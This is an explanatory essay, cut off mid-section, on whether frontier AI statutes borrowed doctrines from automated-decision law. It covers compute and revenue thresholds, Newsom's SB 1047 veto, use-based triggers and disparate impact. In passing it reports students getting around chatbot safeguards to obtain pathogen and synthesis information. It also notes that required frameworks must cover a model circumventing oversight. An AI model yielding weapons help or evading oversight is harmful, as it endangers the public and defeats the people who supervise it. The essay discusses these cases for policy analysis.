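# Legal doctrines borrowed from automated-decision law in the regulation of frontier AI models

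## Automated-decision law, frontier law and how to tell whether a doctrine was borrowed

Automated-decision law governs systems that make or strongly influence decisions about individuals, such as a bank's software for scoring loan applicants, and also covers decisions on hiring and public benefits. Frontier law consists of the statutes, bills and codes whose duties attach to frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability) or to the companies that develop them. The same law seldom covers both the bank and the developer. Parts of automated-decision law date from the 1960s, while frontier law is about three years old. A good deal of frontier law resembles the older field, including its written risk assessments, outside audits, human oversight and duties of care. Whether legislators took these tools from automated-decision law is a historical question, separate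 from whether the tools work on frontier models.

The bank makes a decision about an identifiable person, so a law can order it to notify that person, give reasons, correct errors in their file or have an employee review the decision. A laboratory that releases a model is not making a decision about any particular person. If a terrorist used the model to help make a pathogen, the people killed might never have heard of the laboratory, and nobody could have sent them a notice.

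The bank also knows that its score is meant to predict whether a borrower will repay, and a few years later it can compare the predictions with the repayments. A general-purpose model writes software, drafts letters, answers questions about virology and carries out tasks on the web, and its developer learns of many uses only after release. In *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that a duty to test such models for misuse is hard to meet because they often have no clearly defined intended use.

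Failures are also easier to count in automated decision-making. A lender makes thousands of decisions, and anyone with the records can work out how often it refuses each group. The committee gave failure rates for two of its examples of bad automated systems. Toronto used a system to predict unsafe bacteria levels at its beaches, and the beaches stayed open on 64 per cent of the days when the water was unsafe. A tool that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis missed two thirds of the cases. No comparable rate exists for pandemics that began with a chatbot. The committee called the risks of frontier models "for the moment, speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic. It wrote that in May 2025 about models such as OpenAI's o3, which are now well behind the frontier, so the judgement may be out of date. The shortage of cases will last longer, and a law meant to prevent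 catastrophes can't wait for enough of them to calculate a rate.

(The contrast is between two activities, and one model can take part in both. If a bank has a general-purpose model read its loan files, there is an applicant again, and a purpose, and a refusal rate.)

### The laws on automated decisions

The oldest American statutes that govern automated decisions do not mention algorithms. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it applies to hiring algorithms just as it does to interviews and written tests. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people rights over the files that credit bureaus keep on them, and requires lenders to tell applicants when they are turned down because of such a file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending and, as later amended,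 entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons.

Later rules address automation explicitly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use an automated decision system. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools.

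The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields concerned. These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The new dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals attribute a heavier compliance burden than expected to late technical standards and slow national authorities.

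Colorado similarly passed a broad statute in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The replacement covers "consequential decisions", which are decisions about a person's access to work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public services. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give technical documentation to deployers (the businesses that use a system on other people). Deployers must give notice, explain adverse outcomes and offer human review. These duties start on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general's detailed rules were still an interim draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for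 at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's statute, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, treats that date as the real beginning of compliance in this field.

### The laws on frontier models

The EU put its frontier rules in a separate chapter of the same AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers (the EU's word for developers) of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. The 2026 amendments did not change this chapter's dates, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission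 has had the power to demand information, get access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

California's legislature made the first American attempt with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, submit to audits, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed a pared-down successor, SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on their models and notify the state of serious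 safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a frontier framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The American statutes define "catastrophic risk" roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in certain listed ways.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains how the amended version of March 2026 came to closely resemble SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also requires a yearly independent audit, as neither California nor New York does. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the details,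 but it describes New York's law with its original thresholds, which the March amendment had removed. In September California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (private bodies that check AI developers' controls) and create a public registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises both.

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits, incident reports and risk frameworks that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) covers Representative Lori Trahan's revised version and two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act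 would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

| Law | Date | Status in December 2026 | Covered party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, Civil Rights Act (US) | 1964 | In force | Employers |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | 1970 | In force | Credit bureaus and those who use their reports |
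| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | 1974 | In force | Lenders |
| GDPR (EU) | 2016 | In force; applies since May 2018 | Organisations that process personal data |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | 2019 | In force | Federal departments |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | 2021 | In force; enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies |
| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | 2024 | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers and deployers |
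| SB 24-205 (Colorado) | 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | Developers and deployers |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | May 2026 | Duties start 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers |
| AI Act, general-purpose chapter (EU) | 2024 | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Code of Practice (EU) | July 2025 | Voluntary | Providers that sign it |
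| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Vetoed | Developers of the most expensive models |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
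| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | September 2026 | Signed; auditor registry due by January 2029 | Verification organizations and AI auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | July 2026 | Bill, since revised | Frontier developers, by size |
| MONITOR Act (US) | 2026 | Bill | Developers of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | 2026 | Discussion draft | AI companies |

These dates complicate the idea that frontier law simply borrowed from an established field. The Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models sixteen months before the first high-risk duties begin. SB 53 has bound developers in California since January 2026, a year ahead of the state's own regulations on automated decisions. Anyone who copied from Colorado's 2024 statute copied provisions that no company ever had to obey. Drafters can copy wording from rules that have not taken effect, but they can learn from experience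 only under the credit and employment statutes, the GDPR, Canada's directive and New York City's audits.

### What counts as evidence of borrowing

The best evidence that a doctrine was borrowed is reused text or an explicit reference from one law to another. For example, Cooley found that New York's amended RAISE Act has a definition of a frontier model "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's statute, and that it also copies the defined term "catastrophic risk" and the requirements for frameworks. But both are frontier laws, so this copying doesn't show borrowing from automated-decision law.

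The EU's 2026 amendments did extend a rule from automated-decision law to AI models in general. The AI Act had allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where they strictly needed it to find and correct bias. The amendments gave the same permission, with the same safeguards, to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The borrowing is certain because the new provision expressly refers to the old article. The recital illustrates the need with tools that score people's applications for permits and licences. The extended rule still addresses discrimination and does not cover weapons or loss of control.

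Even shared wording must be traced to its source before it counts as evidence of borrowing. California's general definition of artificial intelligence, enacted in 2024 through a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, reappears almost word for word in SB 53. Both texts follow a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so the wording did not originate in automated-decision law.

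Shared drafters or committees are weaker evidence of borrowing. People who have just worked on a hiring-algorithm bill probably carry some of it into their next bill, but they may also deliberately keep the two apart. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, is an example of deliberate separation. It directed federal agencies to assess their automated systems for disparate impacts, meaning unequal outcomes between protected groups. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the Commerce Department. The drafters based that reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, so the two provisions had different legal origins.

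Similarity of function is the weakest evidence that a doctrine was borrowed. A tenant-screening company and a frontier developer may both have to document a product's risks before launch, but two groups of legislators, neither able to inspect the product, may have come up with that requirement independently. When similarity is the only evidence, "parallel" is more accurate than "borrowed".

### The California hearing paper

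The best single piece of evidence on whether frontier law borrowed from automated-decision law is a paper the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53. The paper was for a hearing on both automated decision systems and frontier models, which made the hearing the likeliest place for the two fields to mix. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, was also carrying AB 1018, a bill that would have given people notice of automated decisions, a chance to opt out and correct data, and a right to appeal.

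The committee began by separating automated decision systems from frontier models. It described the former as fairly simple tools with a narrow purpose, whose failures are common and concrete, and the latter as broad, fast-improving and dangerous in ways still under dispute. Each half of the paper covers the risks and remedies for one technology.

Both halves include three of the same remedies: assessment before release, examination by outsiders and incident reports. Only the half on automated decisions includes notice, opt-out, correction and appeal, as expected, since the half on frontier models involves no applicant. The half on frontier models includes shutdown capabilities, whistleblower protection and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

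The sources cited for the shared remedies also differ. For audits of automated decisions, the committee cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles from 2022, and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. It also described the hiring-audit firms that appeared after New York City passed its law. For audits of frontier models, it cited different sources, including the developer Anthropic, which had compared the testing it wanted with the regimes for food, medicine, automobiles and aerospace. It did not mention the New York firms again. This is evidence against direct borrowing, at least in the reasons people gave.

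One argument did carry over from automated-decision law to frontier regulation. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group on frontier models. Its draft report, which the committee quoted, favoured outside evaluators partly because developers tend to come from different groups and places than the people AI harms most. That concern clearly belongs to the study of biased algorithms.

The veto message, which the committee reprinted at length, goes further. In it, Newsom objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, has a part in critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Those are the tests of automated-decision law, and his objection was the clearest attempt to apply that field's approach to frontier models. Yet SB 53, which Newsom did sign, attaches its duties to frontier models and their developers, just as SB 1047 had.

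This shows that California's lawmakers were considering both fields at the same time. But a background paper contains no operative text, so it cannot show that anyone copied a clause.

### Rival ancestors

Almost every tool in frontier law could equally well have come from a body of law other than automated-decision law, or from company practice. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, is a strong candidate for the source of the duties of care. New York's first version of the RAISE Act used phrases familiar to American personal-injury lawyers. It barred the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, with the developer's conduct a "substantial factor" in it.

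Deadlines for incident reports resemble those in data-breach law. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours, the same time the GDPR gives a company to tell the regulator about a breach, which suggests borrowing but doesn't prove it. New York's law shows clearer signs of borrowing from financial supervision. Cooley describes a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, with registration-style disclosure statements and a fee on large developers to fund their oversight.

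The frontier framework has the best-documented origin of all, and it came from a company policy rather than a law. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's measured capabilities, in September 2023, and most large developers adopted similar policies. In March 2025 Anthropic told Newsom's working group that nothing required companies to have such a policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to describe it publicly. Six months later SB 53 required the largest companies to do both.

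Product safety and environmental review are harder to place because automated-decision law may have descended from them too. In the 2023 article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued that lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic were converging on risk regulation of AI, which means assessing the risks in advance, reducing them, and then going ahead. Kaminski called this a "legal transplant with multiple possible origins" and distinguished four versions. American agencies developed a heavily quantitative version between the 1960s and the 1980s. Another treats assessment as a form of democratic oversight, on the model of the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study and publish a project's effects before approving it. A British version directs regulators' attention to where the risks are greatest. A corporate version, enterprise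 risk management, lets a company organise its own controls, and NIST's framework is the leading example.

Kaminski wrote about self-driving cars, hiring tools and access to health care before any American frontier statute existed, but the argument still affects how to interpret the resemblances between frontier law and automated-decision law. If impact assessments for hiring tools came from environmental review, an assessment duty in frontier law may have come from there too, without being borrowed from automated-decision law. SB 53, which has each developer write its own framework with national and international standards in mind, looks most like the corporate version.

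The same article warns that risk regulation arrives with "policy baggage", some of which is visible in the frontier statutes. Risk regulation tends to assume that people will use the technology and to look for ways of fixing it. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would each have forbidden the release of some models, but the laws that California and New York eventually enacted do not. Risk regulation also seldom compensates the injured, and civil penalties under SB 53 go to the state. It works best on harms that people can quantify, and the frontier statutes give figures for the size of the harm (50 casualties, a billion dollars) but none for its probability, which is the other half of any risk calculation.

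### Four questions of fit

Four questions help most in judging whether a doctrine works, which its origin alone does not settle. The first is whom the doctrine protects. A right to reasons or to an appeal needs a person who can exercise it. When the potential victims are the public at large, a doctrine built on such rights needs a new beneficiary or has to operate without one.

What an assessor must know beforehand also matters. An impact assessment for a loan score can start from the score's purpose and the people who will apply. Without these, the assessor needs another starting point, such as a list of dangerous capabilities.

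Measurement is harder under automated-decision law than the contrast with frontier models suggests. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the data journalist Meredith Broussard, who counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, most of them impossible to satisfy together. An auditor must therefore choose a definition before measuring fairness. Once that choice is made, the auditor can count outcomes, whereas frontier auditors can measure what a model does in a test and must infer from that what it might do in the world.

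The last question is who can prevent the harm. The developer of the sepsis tool had found it accurate in internal tests, but its failure showed up in the hospitals that used it. Toronto's officials could have overruled the beach predictions on any morning of the season, but never did. In both cases, someone close to the decision could have caught the error. With a frontier model, that person may be a stranger who intends harm, in which case only the developer can prevent it, before release.

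## Regulating by use or by model capability

Automated-decision law imposes duties when someone uses a system for a purpose listed in the statute or lets it influence a consequential decision. Using a program that sorts documents by similarity may therefore trigger many duties when a recruiter runs it on job applications, but none when a librarian runs it on journal articles. Frontier law attaches duties to the model itself, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

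### Triggers based on use

Article 22 of the GDPR has the narrowest trigger of this kind because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender can avoid it by giving an employee a real part in the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

Annex III of the AI Act lists specific uses in eight areas, including policing and critical infrastructure. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of those uses, unless it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

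Colorado lists the areas of life it regulates but not the specific uses of AI within them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. A substantial factor included any AI output that assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is narrower because the output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to concerns about overregulation.

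| Law | Part the software must play | What the decision or use must concern |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Sole basis of the decision | Anything with legal or similarly significant effects on a person |
| AI Act, high-risk list | Intended for a listed use, with material influence on the outcome | Specific uses in eight areas |
| Colorado, 2024 | Makes the decision or is a substantial factor in it | Education, work, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services |
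| Colorado, 2026 | Materially influences the decision | The same areas without legal services |

Drafters of automated-decision law copied from one another. Colorado's 2024 act took the phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" from the GDPR, and the bill as introduced reproduced four exemptions from the AI Act almost word for word. The introduced bill also had rules for general-purpose models, which it defined much as the AI Act does. Like the AI Act, it required their developers to adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training content and document the model for businesses that build on it. Here text moved from general-purpose model rules into an automated-decision bill, but legislators removed it before passage.

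Colorado's 2026 statute has an exclusion for general-purpose models. It does not count a conversational tool as decision technology if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids that use. An employer who uses such a chatbot to rank job applicants is probably still covered, because the employer intends it for that purpose. The chatbot's developer has no obligations under the statute, because its policy forbids that use.

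### From "high risk" to "systemic risk" in the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, recounts that the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications to be high-risk and had in mind models for single tasks, such as classifying images. Whoever built a high-risk system would get the necessary information from suppliers. A company that supplied a pre-trained model would only have to cooperate, like a supplier of data or network services.

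The Act's four tiers (banned, high, limited and minimal risk) classify uses, which fails for a product with no stated purpose. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that a general-purpose model has no specific purpose that would place it in a tier. The two obvious ways to assign it one were both bad. If a model is high-risk because someone could use it for hiring, every general-purpose model is high-risk. If it becomes high-risk only once someone uses it for hiring, the duties begin after training is over and may fall on a company that can do little to change the model.

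The Council, where the member states negotiate, went through three positions in about a year. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, wanted to exclude general-purpose systems altogether. France, in the first half of 2022, added a title that applied some of the high-risk duties to them in high-risk scenarios. The Council adopted its position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. That position kept the French approach and left the details for later. A provider could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms, much as a developer can in Colorado today.

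The European Parliament was slower and so had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 put duties directly on the providers of foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks. These duties were still in the title on high-risk uses, but they no longer depended on a model having a high-risk use. France, Germany and Italy resisted in the autumn, and the negotiators did not reach agreement until 8 December, after a 36-hour negotiation, according to Gstrein and colleagues.

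The settlement gave general-purpose models their own risk category. All providers must document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Kutterer finds elements of two recent EU laws on internet platforms in this deal. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess "systemic risks". The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" once it passes certain thresholds, including numbers of users, and lets the company argue otherwise. The AI Act's new category takes its name from the Digital Services Act and its mechanism from the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act also treats having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one sign of a model's high impact, and the gatekeeper test includes the same number of business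 users. This is good evidence that the EU's frontier trigger came from platform law and not from automated-decision law. A count of users measures roughly the right thing for platforms, whose risks are systemic because so many people use them, but the transfer to AI was awkward because a model can be dangerous with only one user.

Scholars disagree about how far the new category breaks with the rest of the Act. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, treat the general-purpose provisions as later additions that depart from the Act's product-safety framework. Kutterer is not convinced that they abandon the risk-based approach. Both views are defensible, because the provisions still base the weight of duties on risk but classify models instead of uses.

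### Compute thresholds

Under Article 51 of the final Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent ones. Regulators would struggle to apply that test to a model whose training has just begun. The article therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on decimal numbers). A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, because of specific characteristics, does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

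The American threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations, and developers have no comparable way to rebut it. Biden's 2023 executive order used the figure as a stopgap until the Commerce Department settled on something better. SB 1047 combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million, and SB 53 kept the figure but dropped the cost. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and so does the Illinois statute, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

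Legislators worry about what a model can do, which compute predicts only roughly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute still seemed a good basis for regulation. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and "scaling laws" relate the compute and data used in it to the model's prediction error. A regulator could therefore forecast roughly how capable a model would be before it existed. The chips and electricity needed for large training runs are scarce enough to track, and few companies can afford such runs, so regulating by compute places little burden on small firms and ordinary users.

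Caputo argued in January 2025 that the relationship between training compute and capability was weakening, because developers were getting their gains from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These gains involve two kinds of computation, which the statutes treat differently. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers after pretraining, is still training. SB 53's definition expressly counts it, and New York's count also includes later modifications. Inference, the computation used to run the model, does not count towards the American thresholds. A model just below a threshold can therefore outperform one above it if its user pays for longer reasoning or runs many copies together. Caputo also noted that the EU's rules cover "models", while more of the danger may come from the systems and agents that people build on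 them.

Falling compute requirements are a bigger problem for a fixed compute threshold. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. If a model needed just over 10^26 operations to reach that ability, a model trained two years later would need about 1.1 × 10^25. The later model would fall outside all three American statutes and barely inside the EU's presumption, and a year after that, a new model with the same ability would fall outside the presumption too. The ability would be as dangerous as before, and many more people could afford it.

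The threshold of 10^26 operations will also cover more models over time, including many that will be far behind the frontier by 2030. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful at the time of writing.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on the danger. Raising it keeps the law focused on the most advanced models but exempts other models that have the ability that prompted the law. Lowering it keeps those models covered but also brings in many ordinary firms. Useful help with making a pathogen requires a fixed level of ability, which stays dangerous however far the frontier advances. Abilities that nobody has seen yet will probably appear first in the most advanced models. The EU's definition of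 high-impact capabilities compares each model with the best ones, so it suits only the danger from these new abilities.

### The revenue test

California, New York and Illinois impose further duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

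A test based on annual revenue can be misleading. A laboratory with rich investors can spend billions on training before it sells anything, and it would not have to publish a frontier framework, while a competitor with a popular app would. A supermarket chain with revenue above $500 million would count as a large frontier developer as soon as it trained one model above the compute threshold. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also be above $500 million for many months before the extra duties apply. Before the March 2026 amendment, New York identified large developers by a compute-based test, which would have been better at covering the laboratory with no sales.

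### Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) is the best-known attack on compute thresholds. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might be warranted. He objected mainly to using a compute threshold to decide which models the bill covered.

Newsom's argument started from the fact that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, as it was designed to do.

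The next premise was that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security. Evidence for this includes a 2022 experiment, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the system had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules potentially more lethal than any known agent. The system was far below any compute threshold now in law.

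Newsom next objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This was accurate, but it is a flaw in the bill only if those three factors determine how dangerous a model is. They do in lending and hiring, but Newsom's message offered no argument that they do in general.

Newsom concluded from this that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. This was overstated, because the duties, which included a duty of reasonable care, fell on the developers of large models and on companies that supply the computing power to train them, as the opening lines of his message said. A shop that used a covered model to write product descriptions would have had no duties, although the developer might have passed on some of its costs.

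The last demand in the message was for rules that are based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and keep pace with the technology. Few people would oppose this, but it doesn't favor use-based rules, because a list of uses can also go out of date.

Newsom's complaints about small models and about settings call for different laws. Legislators need a better measure of capability than compute if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, but they don't need to measure capability at all if only the setting matters. A law based on his three criteria could easily have missed the kind of model he warned about. The altered drug-discovery system, for example, made no critical decision about anyone and needed no sensitive personal data.

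SB 53 has none of the three criteria, but it addresses the demand for rules that keep pace with the technology. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

### A weapons attack without a consequential decision

Someone could ask a general-purpose model for help in making a pathogen. The California committee reported a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tried roughly this with several chatbots. Within an hour they had got around the safeguards and obtained a list of four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for synthesising them and the names of DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The exercise is enough to test the legal triggers, but it can't show how much the chatbots would add to a real attack, because the students made nothing and there was no comparison group using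 an ordinary search engine.

None of the older triggers applies. Article 22 of the GDPR and both Colorado statutes are ruled out because the model has made no decision about anyone. The AI Act's high-risk list does not include making weapons. The deployer is also the attacker, so nobody is there to perform a deployer's duties.

Defenders of use-based rules can reasonably reply that legislators wrote these lists for other problems and can write longer ones. A law could require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen every order, which would work against an attacker whether the instructions came from a large model, a small one or a textbook. The paper on the MIT exercise recommended such screening, along with outside evaluation of models before release. The AI Act's list already goes beyond decisions about individuals to include critical infrastructure. Use-based rules also have no threshold that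 a new training method could undermine, and they don't burden a model's millions of harmless uses.

This reply is strong where a law-abiding business, such as a DNA supplier, stands between the model and the harm. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where the attacker may need little more than a computer and the model. It is weakest for harm that begins inside the developer's company. According to Morrison Foerster, the frameworks that California and New York require must cover catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A use-based law could cover this risk only by listing the development of a powerful model as a regulated use, and it would then have to define which models are powerful.

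Legislators can use more than one trigger. Caputo describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sector-specific rules, and the EU has both. When a general-purpose model is built into a hiring tool, the high-risk rules apply too. The older triggers are still right for the harms they were written for, but they aren't enough on their own for a law on catastrophic risk.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed regulating the company rather than the use or the model, with coverage triggered by something like the company's spending on AI research and development. Much of what makes a frontier developer safe or unsafe is not specific to any one model, such as how well it guards its models against theft and what it does with them internally. A spending threshold is also less likely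 to become outdated than a compute threshold, because it still counts money that a company moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The American statutes already partly regulate companies rather than models. A company comes under them by training a model above the threshold, but its frontier framework must then cover its security and internal governance. New York goes further and forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is a loose precedent from automated-decision law. It imposes duties on credit bureaus as a type of company, though it identifies them by their business rather than their size.

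Spending is still an imperfect proxy. A rule based on it would cover a rich company with unremarkable models and miss a small one that fine-tunes a freely downloadable model for virology. It would also do little once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen. Supporters can answer that dangerous new abilities will appear first at the few companies that can afford to develop them, and that supervising those companies gives everyone else time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap. This depends on the number of companies staying small, but Caputo expected many more to reach the frontier if pretraining stopped being the main route. It also depends on how long the others have to prepare. If the compute needed for a given ability did fall to a third every year, an ability that first cost $1 billion in computing would cost about $37 million three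 years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

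## Discrimination law and the definition of harm

Frontier AI laws use thresholds of computing power or revenue to determine which companies they cover, but they must also define the harm those companies have to prevent. Their definitions have little in common with automated-decision law, which is largely about discrimination. The American frontier statutes leave discrimination out. The EU's Code of Practice listed it as a compulsory risk for two drafts, then placed it under less demanding requirements.

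### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, and the plaintiff has to prove intent. Disparate impact means unjustified differences in outcomes between protected groups, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in a case against Duke Power, a North Carolina utility that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work.

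Software often produces disparate impact without anyone intending it. A program trained on past hiring decisions may mark applicants down for gaps in their employment. Mothers have more gaps than fathers, so the program rejects more women, even if it has no data on applicants' sex.

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can still lose if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative (one that would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity) and the employer refuses to adopt it.

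With a written test, somebody had to devise a less discriminatory alternative and show that it worked. Software makes such alternatives much easier to find. A developer can train hundreds of versions of a scoring model on different inputs, and many of them will be about equally accurate while rejecting different people. Suppose one version predicts job performance correctly 80 per cent of the time and rejects far more women than men, while another is right 79.5 per cent of the time and nearly closes the gap. The employer would struggle to explain why it needs the first. But the law does not specify how much accuracy an employer must give up to reduce a disparity, so there would be real disagreement over whether it had to use a version that was five percentage points less accurate.

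### The impact ratio

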